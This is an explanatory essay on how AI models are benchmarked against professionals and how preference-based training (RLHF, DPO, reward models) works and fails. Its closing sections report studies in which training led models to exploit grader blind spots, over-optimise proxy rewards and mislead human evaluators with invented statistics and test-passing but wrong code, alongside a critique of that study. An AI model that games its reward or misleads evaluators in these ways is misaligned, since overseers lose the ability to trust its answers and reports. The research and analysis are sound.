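There is good evidence that RLI's projects are harder than GDPval's tasks. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while RLI has many projects in 3D modeling, architecture, video and audio. For these, agents often have to operate graphical software and check the result by looking at it or listening to it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. The agents did well on interactive charts and written reports, which are more like GDPval's tasks.

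Project length seems to matter less. In the mid-2026 results, success on RLI did not fall as projects took professionals longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some projects that take people hours, such as digital art, but fail at some that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

Evaluators could still be biased against AI, because they know which deliverable is the professional's. Bias isn't needed to explain why they would reject a corrupted file or a video missing most of its length. But between a third and two-thirds of the 2025 deliverables were not corrupted, incomplete or inconsistent, and bias could have affected how evaluators judged the quality of those. Freelancers also chose which work to sell to the researchers and probably picked good examples, which would make the professional standard higher than that of their usual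 work.

A score of 41.3% may also be further from parity than it sounds. RLI's middle verdict covers any acceptable deliverable that satisfies the brief as well as the original. A second freelancer of equal skill would probably earn at least that verdict on most projects, and so score well above 50%. Measuring that freelancer's score would require the human-against-human control that GDPval lacks.

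### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a cleaner comparison because automated tests and human reviewers can both evaluate the same code. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which proposed changes, or patches, to merge into the shared code. They may not want a patch that passes every test if it is badly documented or hard to maintain.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a small comparison of this kind in August 2025. According to METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that could be merged without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed. The original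 maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task, so even these rejected patches could have saved some time.

The reviewers in that study were not the maintainers, and they did not judge any human-written patches under the same conditions, so they might have rejected those too.

A larger METR study in March 2026 addressed both problems. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches were attempts at 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code automatically, and came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged.

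They accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated test scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Nearly a third of the original gap therefore came from holding AI to a standard that finished human work often failed.

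The maintainers may have become stricter over the years or judged inconsistently. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were probably close to mergeable. They also lacked the automated tests that normally accompany a review.

The adjustment is rough. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the model in the example could have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch.

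METR helped the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, one of the main faults in the 2025 study. But each model had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not hold for models from late 2026.

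Passing a test is also different from winning a comparison. METR suspects that similar lessons apply to GDPval-AA, but the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR never chose between an AI patch and a human one. A model could have most of its patches rejected and still do well in such comparisons if the human patches were also flawed.

### When the professionals do worse

Some results favor the models more strongly than GDPval does. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study by Mercor in which 12 certified public accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience, worked on four month-end closing tasks. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and hand in a table of results.

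The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Each criterion it met cost $0.21, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

Graders' taste has little effect on this result because the tasks have checkable answers. Weak participants are also unlikely to explain it, since even the best accountant scored below Opus 5. But the scoring was severe, because the tasks' hidden requirements built on each other and missing a single number could lose most of the points. The tasks were simplified versions of ones that Mercor had designed to defeat AI models. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

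The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company, and nobody tested how they dealt with clients. Barton says the tasks ended up testing what AI does best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions. With four tasks and 12 people, the study is good evidence about this kind of exercise but weak evidence about accounting as a job.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject because it recruits experts and sells data and evaluations to AI developers. A result that shows both rapid progress and the need for new benchmarks suits that business, but Barton publishes the main reasons for caution, including the authors' low expectations.

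GPT-5, one of the older models, scored about 69% on these tasks, while the accountants averaged 37%. Without that human baseline, readers could easily have thought the model's score was mediocre. In GDPval, the same model won or tied only 38.8% of its comparisons with professionals. It lost mainly because of formatting, which would matter little in a table of figures. The tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a model can fall below parity on preference and still beat professionals on accuracy in a narrower kind of work.

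### Tests chosen to be hard

A low score can also mean that the test's makers looked for tasks that AI fails. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched a benchmark called GDPx in November 2026. The *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12.0%.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had the top GDPx score, 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. In the same month, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

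For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. They criticize GDPval for choosing its occupations by their share of the economy. They also discuss the expertise needed to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, which suggests that they selected tasks partly for being hard for AI. If every task in a test had to meet that condition, the models used for the selection would average below 20% however well professionals did.

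The leaderboard doesn't include scores for professionals, so it doesn't show whether 19.3% is below, equal to or above a human expert's score. The accountants' 37% is a reason not to assume that experts would score close to 100%.

Two other features lower the scores. In law and finance, a model normally gets credit only for a fully correct answer, and at launch almost every model scored zero in both. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, safety filters sometimes block a model from attempting the task. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. Refusals may matter to a company that needs the work done, but they are weak evidence of what the model could have done.

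Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, completed an average of 65% of the rubric.

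The result was similar for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. This evidence is useful because the organization that set the tasks knows exactly what it wants from the work. But 11 tasks from one research group are a narrow sample. METR's maintainers also rejected human work that had once met their projects' standards, so an employee's finished work should be graded anonymously in the same way before anyone interprets 65% as a third short of human performance.

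### Longer tasks and shorter requests in GDPval

GDPval's results give a reason not to apply its average win rate to professional work in general. Win rates fell as tasks got longer, and half of the 220 tasks take five hours or less, while only about a quarter take more than ten.

Each task counts equally in the score, though a 100-hour project contains as much work as fifty 2-hour tasks. Suppose a model wins 60% of its 2-hour tasks and 30% of its 10-hour tasks, and the test has equal numbers of each. Its win rate is 45% when every task counts equally, but 35% when each task counts in proportion to its hours.

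Patwardhan and colleagues didn't lengthen or shorten any tasks, so their results don't establish that length itself makes work hard for AI. The longer tasks may involve different occupations and files. RLI, whose projects vary more in kind, shows no decline in AI performance as projects get longer. Length is probably a reasonable guide to difficulty for AI within similar work, but it doesn't appear to be one across animation, accounting and music.

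The evidence on context is stronger because the researchers changed the prompts. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data, how to approach the problem, and what format the requester expected.

In the golf club task, for instance, a shortened request might say only that the concierge team needs a guide to reservations. The model would have to discover that one file holds the steps and the other the screenshots, and guess that the guide should work in print and on screen. An experienced concierge would already know much of this.

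However, the experiment doesn't show that people handle incomplete requests better than GPT-5. The original human deliverables, if they were still the comparison, were made by the people who wrote the tasks and knew exactly what they wanted. Other professionals given the same short requests might also pick the wrong format, so testing them would show how much of the drop is specific to AI. The experiment also tested GPT-5 on an early version of the tasks, and newer models may handle incomplete requests better.

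### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The measures differ in several ways at once:

| Measure | What counts as success | Human result | Result for leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | a client would accept the work, and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's | the professional's work sets the standard | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| METR, March 2026 | a maintainer would merge the patch | 68% accepted | 24 points below test scores, after adjustment (models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
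| Mercor's accounting tasks | criteria for a correct table of results | about 37% | 100% (Claude Opus 5) |
| GDPx | task criteria, with no partial credit in law and finance | none listed | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | a rubric based on standards for employees | none given | 65% in October 2026 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |

The effect of a stricter standard is clearest in METR's study. The models, tasks and patches stayed the same and only the standard for success changed, so the 24-point gap can't come from harder tasks or older models. It is the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer in three software projects. Nobody has measured the corresponding gap between winning a GDPval comparison and satisfying a client.

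The shortened prompts isolate the effect of context for one model. But they don't help much to explain the gap between GDPval and RLI, because the freelancers' briefs and files were also meant to contain everything needed for the project. Missing context is more likely to matter when a company uses either test to predict how a model will perform on its own work.

Newer models explain much of the improvement within a test, but they can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI. Differences in the tasks probably help explain that gap, since RLI depends heavily on visual and audio software. It's unclear how much they contribute because the evaluators also differed. RLI's evaluators knew which work was human and spent an average of 11 minutes on a verdict, while GDPval's experts were partly blinded and spent over an hour.

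The organizers could swap the grading methods to separate the effect of the evaluators from that of the work. GDPval's experts could say whether a client would accept each file, and new evaluators could judge the RLI projects without knowing who made them. If GPT-5.5's RLI score stayed near 6% under blind grading, bias from knowing the author would be an unlikely cause of the gap. If it rose to 30%, much of the gap would have come from the evaluators. Regrading all 240 projects would take about 137 hours per model, with three verdicts per project and an average of 11.4 minutes per verdict. That is less than a tenth of the time GDPval's experts spend on one model.

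## What does a model inherit when it is trained on preferences?

Developers also use pairwise comparisons to train models. Training makes a model more likely to write what graders would choose, so errors and gaps in their choices carry over to the model. Random grading mistakes mostly weaken the training without changing its direction. Pooling choices from graders who want different things can do more damage, because the training may then favor an answer that does less good on average, or one that most graders would reject in a direct comparison.

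### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers. It writes two answers to the same request, and a grader chooses one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Each comparison adds a loss:

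loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss.

The σ term is the Bradley-Terry probability of the grader's choice, with rewards in place of ratings. The summed loss is the negative logarithm of the product of these probabilities, so minimizing it is equivalent to fitting Bradley-Terry ratings by maximum likelihood. The deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

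Each model on a leaderboard is compared thousands of times. In preference training data, an answer usually appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The reward model has to learn from the text what winning answers have in common so that it can score answers nobody has graded.

Like Elo ratings, rewards have no natural zero, so the reward model can learn which of two bad legal memos is better, but not that both are unfit to send.

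In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal is to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data. The best solution has a simple form:

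new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write A or B before training, and A's reward is higher by 1. After training, the model is 7.4 times as likely to write A as B when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

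reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the request

That last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β × log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − β × log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)))

Here p is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The model then implies that graders would pick the chosen answer 67% of the time.

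Direct preference optimization (DPO) matched or beat a common form of RLHF in tests of sentiment control, summarization and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It is simpler to run, but it relies on the same assumptions about graders because it uses the same likelihood.

### Grader errors shrink the rewards

GDPval's agreement rate fits a simple model in which graders pick the worse deliverable 18% of the time. If errors at that rate strike training labels at random, graders will choose a plainly good answer over a plainly bad one in 82% of comparisons instead of 100%. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches the observed rate, so the reward gap settles at

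log(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52

More data would not widen it. Smaller preferences shrink too, but by less:

| Preference for the better answer | After 18% random flips | Reward gap without flips | Reward gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62.8% | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 78.8% | 2.94 | 1.31 |
| 99% | 81.4% | 4.60 | 1.47 |
| 100% | 82.0% | no limit | 1.52 |

The flips change how much different faults count relative to each other. Suppose 99% of careful graders would reject a guide with a missing step, and 70% would choose the better-looking of two complete guides. The flips reduce the weight of the missing step from 5.4 times that of the layout to 2.8 times. Lowering β would strengthen the training again but wouldn't restore the original ratio.

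The limit of 1.5 applies to pairs that graders compare directly. A reward model that also learns from answers of middling quality can learn a larger gap between good and bad answers, because the gap between good and middling adds to the gap between middling and bad. If good answers beat middling ones 99% of the time before flips, middling ones beat bad ones at the same rate, and every pair appears equally often, the fitted gap between good and bad is about 2.1, compared with 9.2 without flips.

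Real grading errors are also less uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that graders disagree more on complex or ambiguous requests, so plain errors are probably affected less than the table suggests. It also warns that reward models can memorize wrong labels, and the limit on the gap does not apply to memorized labels.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models kept ranking answers about as accurately as before until the researchers had randomly flipped 30% to 40% of the preference labels. The predicted probabilities, however, moved toward 50%, as the arithmetic implies.

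If developers know the flip rate ε, they can correct for it. The correction in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) combines the loss for the label as given with the loss for the opposite label:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss as labeled − ε × loss reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 18%, this comes to 1.28 times the ordinary loss minus 0.28 times the reversed one. At 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

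The flip rate is hard to know, so developers have to tune it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that 5% to 20% covers most real data, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used public data set from Anthropic. Some of that 39% may be honest disagreement, which the correction would treat as error.

### Strong and weak preferences

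A comparison records which answer a grader prefers, but not by how much. Imagine that 55% of graders get a benefit of 1 from having answer A instead of B, while the other 45% get a benefit of 5 from having B instead of A. On average, B is better by

0.45 × 5 − 0.55 × 1 = 1.7

If everyone picks their own favorite, A still wins 55% of the comparisons and gets a reward 0.20 higher than B's. With β at 0.1, a model that started equally likely to write either answer becomes 7.4 times as likely to write A as B.

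*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more concrete case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. Training on these choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives low-income students of information they may need to afford college.

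People with a slight preference may not choose the same way every time, and that inconsistency can reveal some of the preference strength that a single choice doesn't record. If the 55% who prefer A picked it less than about 91% of the time, and the others always picked B, then B would be chosen more often overall.

Votes alone can't always recover the average benefit, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In a version of their example, 20% of graders value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average value is 0.20, and every other answer's is 0.08. If graders choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and an answer worth 1 beats a worthless one 99.3% of the time, every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. If the shares of the two groups are adjusted to make the tie exact and each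 grader votes only once, even unlimited data can't show that A is best.

At that level of consistency, and with many possible answers, no training method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average value. Ordinary RLHF guarantees less, and when the penalty keeps the model near its starting point, the guarantee can get exponentially worse as graders become more decisive. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

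The direct remedy is to ask annotators how strong their preferences are. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), annotators say which of two comparisons has the stronger preference, and training then aims for a wider reward gap in that comparison. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) measures strength by how much people would pay to get the answer they prefer. Money gives everyone the same unit, though a dollar means less to a wealthy grader than to a poor one.

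### Pooling graders amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects graders' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, which can include a grader's income, priorities and instructions. They prove that if every pair of answers is equally common in the data, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled choices ranks the answers by Borda count, which is their average win rate.

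For example, let 60% of graders rank three memos A, B, C and let 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Memo | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority of graders prefer A to each of the others, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted rewards predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. This isn't necessarily bad, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of graders put A last.

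It does mean that, as on a leaderboard, the winner can depend on which other options are included. Nobody in the example ranks C first, yet without C the reward model would favor A. Graders also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked B below C, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if graders' differences act like the same kind of random noise for every answer, the rewards rank answers by their average benefit. That assumption is plausible when graders vary in mood or attention, but not when one group needs something the others can do without.

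### Training when preferences run in circles

A reward model gives each answer a single number, as a rating does, so it can't represent a cycle either. In a symmetric cycle, the rewards are equal, so training doesn't favor any of the answers.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaces the single number for each answer with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on a clock face, and the score for a pair of answers depends on the angle between their arrows. With arrows at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, 12 can beat 4, 4 can beat 8, and 8 can beat 12, each about 70% of the time. If one of the two numbers is the same for every answer, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

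Zhang and colleagues tested this general preference model on data they built to contain cycles. It predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models got 50% to 63% right. The advantage was smaller on RewardBench, a standard test without deliberate cycles, where accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one.

The benefit for trained language models is less clear. In one pair of runs, using the general model instead of Bradley-Terry raised the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 44.2% to 48.3%, but the answers were 20% longer. After adjustment for length, the win rate was 37.7% with the general model and 42.2% with Bradley-Terry.

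A preference model that can represent a cycle still doesn't determine which answer a language model should write. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes finding a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. The method first trains a preference model to estimate how often people would choose one answer over another. The language model then writes an answer, and the preference model compares it with an answer from another model, such as a blend of the language model's current and starting versions. The reward is the estimated chance that people would choose the language model's answer.

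In a symmetric cycle, the Nash solution is to write each answer a third of the time. Munos and colleagues compare this with RLHF in an example with three groups of graders, one slightly smaller than the others. Maximizing the reward puts all the probability on one answer. If that group is slightly larger than the others instead, all the probability moves to another answer, whereas the Nash solution shifts only slightly.

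The contrast is sharpest when training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the smaller group makes up 32.3% of graders, the three fitted rewards differ by only 0.01 from one answer to the next. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a model trained with RLHF would give the answers about 37%, 33% and 30% of the time, which is also close to even.

Nash learning also gives the best possible guarantee of average benefit in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues. It still can't recover how strongly people hold their preferences if the votes don't record it, so it would choose A in the 55% to 45% example. It is also harder to run. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that training a model against itself can be unstable and proposes a more stable version.

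### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models need only rank answers correctly. If the best answer has the highest reward, it doesn't matter whether the gap is 1.5 or 15. By this argument, much of the shrinkage from random errors would be harmless.

The argument holds for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Any reward that ranks the answers correctly picks the same one. Sun and colleagues tested this in more than 12,000 runs, with other reward models in place of human graders. They compared Bradley-Terry with a classifier that learns to label each answer separately as a winner or loser. The classifier usually did better, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

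In RLHF with a penalty, the size of the gaps matters. The table shows three sets of rewards with the same order, for answers that were equally likely before training, with β at 1:

| Rewards of A, B and C | How often the trained model writes each |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 37%, 33%, 30% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 10, 1, 0 | nearly always A |

Small gaps between scores also slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a reward they treated as the true one and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. Training on the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on reward models with more widely spread scores, even though those models ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. With enough training, however, an inaccurate reward model stops helping sooner than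 an accurate one and can start to make answers worse.

Maximizing average reward doesn't always maximize wins, even when the reward is on exactly the right scale. Munos and colleagues give an example that amounts to choosing between two writers. The first writes a report of strength 9 a third of the time and one of strength 1 otherwise. The second always writes a report of strength 2. Because the reward is the logarithm of strength, the first writer has the higher average reward, 0.73 compared with 0.69, but the second wins 50.5% of the comparisons between them.

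The defense by Sun and colleagues also assumes that a correct order exists. In their model, every answer has one true value, and graders depart from it only through individual biases. In a real cycle, or with the 60% and 40% who rank three memos differently, no single order fits all the graders' preferences, so getting the scale right would not settle whose order to use.

### Separate rewards for separate goals

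Developers can avoid some hidden context by keeping different goals apart. In half of HH-RLHF's comparisons, graders chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, and on ordinary requests:

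| Training data | Harmful reply scored above the safe one | Correct about which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, using the low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a distribution of scores for each answer. A reply that is very helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, so ranking answers by the low end of their distributions moves it down. This works even if nobody recorded which goal each grader had in mind. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of this kind of probabilistic model.

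When the goals are known, developers can train a reward model for each and add up the results. A plain sum lets a very high score on one goal make up for failure on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces each reward r with log σ(r), which levels off once an answer is good enough, before adding them. Suppose one report scores 10 for presentation and −3 for accuracy, and another scores 2 for both. The attractive but inaccurate report wins on plain sums, 7 to 4, but the balanced one wins on transformed sums, −0.25 to −3.05.

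If the data show who made each choice, developers can also train a separate reward model for each group of graders. In the memo example, the model for the 60% would put A first, and the one for the 40% would put B first. A law firm could then use the version that suits its partners. However, each group needs enough comparisons of its own, and a model that serves everyone still has to combine the groups. Adding their rewards would give more influence to whichever group judges more consistently, because consistent choices produce larger gaps between rewards. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses a related problem by seeking guarantees for groups as well as for the whole population.

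### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can train on rubrics instead of comparisons. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each task has its own checklist, an AI judge grades the answer against it, and the score becomes the reward. For the concierge's guide, an expert might give 5 points for including every step, 2 for readable screenshots and 1 for branding. A guide with a missing step could earn at most 3 of the 8 points, however good it looked. In a comparison, how much the missing step hurts the guide depends on how many graders notice it.

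The method is spreading to work with no answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used expert-written rubrics to train models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters to follow complex instructions. The gains carried over to tests of AI agents that were not used in training. In another project, combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than either alone. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rubrics as a more detailed training signal.

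Rubrics make priorities explicit, but someone still has to choose them. Five points for completeness and one for branding may suit one golf club but not another. The AI judge can also misread the work, and any criterion the rubric's author forgot earns no reward. In JudgmentBench, the study of legal work, rubric scores recovered the intended order of quality much less accurately than combined comparisons did. A model trained on rubrics alone could therefore miss qualities that experts recognize but don't think to write down. Developers could use rubrics for the facts and steps an answer must contain, and comparisons for the rest.

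## Do models trained on preferences learn to look right instead of being right?

They can, because training on preferences rewards any answer that graders approve, including wrong answers whose errors they miss. Researchers dispute how often this outweighs real improvement. The best-known experiment with human graders withheld information that the model needed to answer correctly, and a recent study traces most of chatbots' flattery to earlier stages of training. None of the experiments below trained a model on verdicts from professionals who, like GDPval's graders, had an hour and the reference files.

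### How training exploits a blind spot

Graders who overlook some errors in a test distort the score by a limited amount, because the answers are already written. But during training the model keeps writing new answers, and the graders' verdicts determine which kinds it writes more often, so a kind of error that graders overlook can become more common.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 40% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a hidden one. Graders approve 80% of the correct answers (some sound too hesitant), 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with hidden errors. In each round of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval rate:

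| Rounds of training | Answers approved | Answers correct | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 50% | 26% |
| 2 | 81% | 79% | 86% |
| 10 | 84% | 61% | 90% |
| 20 | 87% | 32% | 90% |

The first two rounds make the model much more accurate because they remove nearly all the obvious errors. Most of the errors that remain are ones that graders miss. In later rounds, approval can rise only if hidden errors replace correct answers, so accuracy falls.

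If graders approved only 60% of the hidden errors, accuracy would keep rising and reach 99% after ten rounds. The long-run result therefore depends on whether graders approve convincing errors more often than correct answers. Stopping early or strongly penalizing movement away from the starting model also limits the damage.

### Reward over-optimization

In RLHF, a model can exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the graders'. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimized a language model's answers for a smaller model's score and tracked the gold model's score.

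The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the term "overoptimization" for the second phase, in which a higher score from the proxy means a lower true reward. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b log d)

best-of-n selection: d × (a − b × d)

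Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing from more answers would make the result worse. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

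Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at the same distance from the starting model. Direct preference optimization and similar methods drop the reward model but still have the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4 judging success.

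Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human graders, so they could measure only the gap between a proxy and its grader. Measuring the gap between graders and the truth requires human graders and questions with known answers.

### Can training make people worse at spotting errors?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

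The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students experienced in programming. They had 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program, and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
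| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators seemed to be trying at least as hard as before, since those checking programs spent slightly more time on the trained model's work. After training, the first model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, such as made-up statistics. The second wrote programs that were harder to read and could be wrong yet pass every test an evaluator thought of.

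In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

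The critics then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. The 72% doesn't rule out the finding that errors became harder to spot, because accuracy can rise at the same time, as the table of training rounds shows. The original experiment is still evidence about an unfavorable case, in which the model usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, but it is weak evidence that ordinary preference training misleads people.

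### Length and flattery

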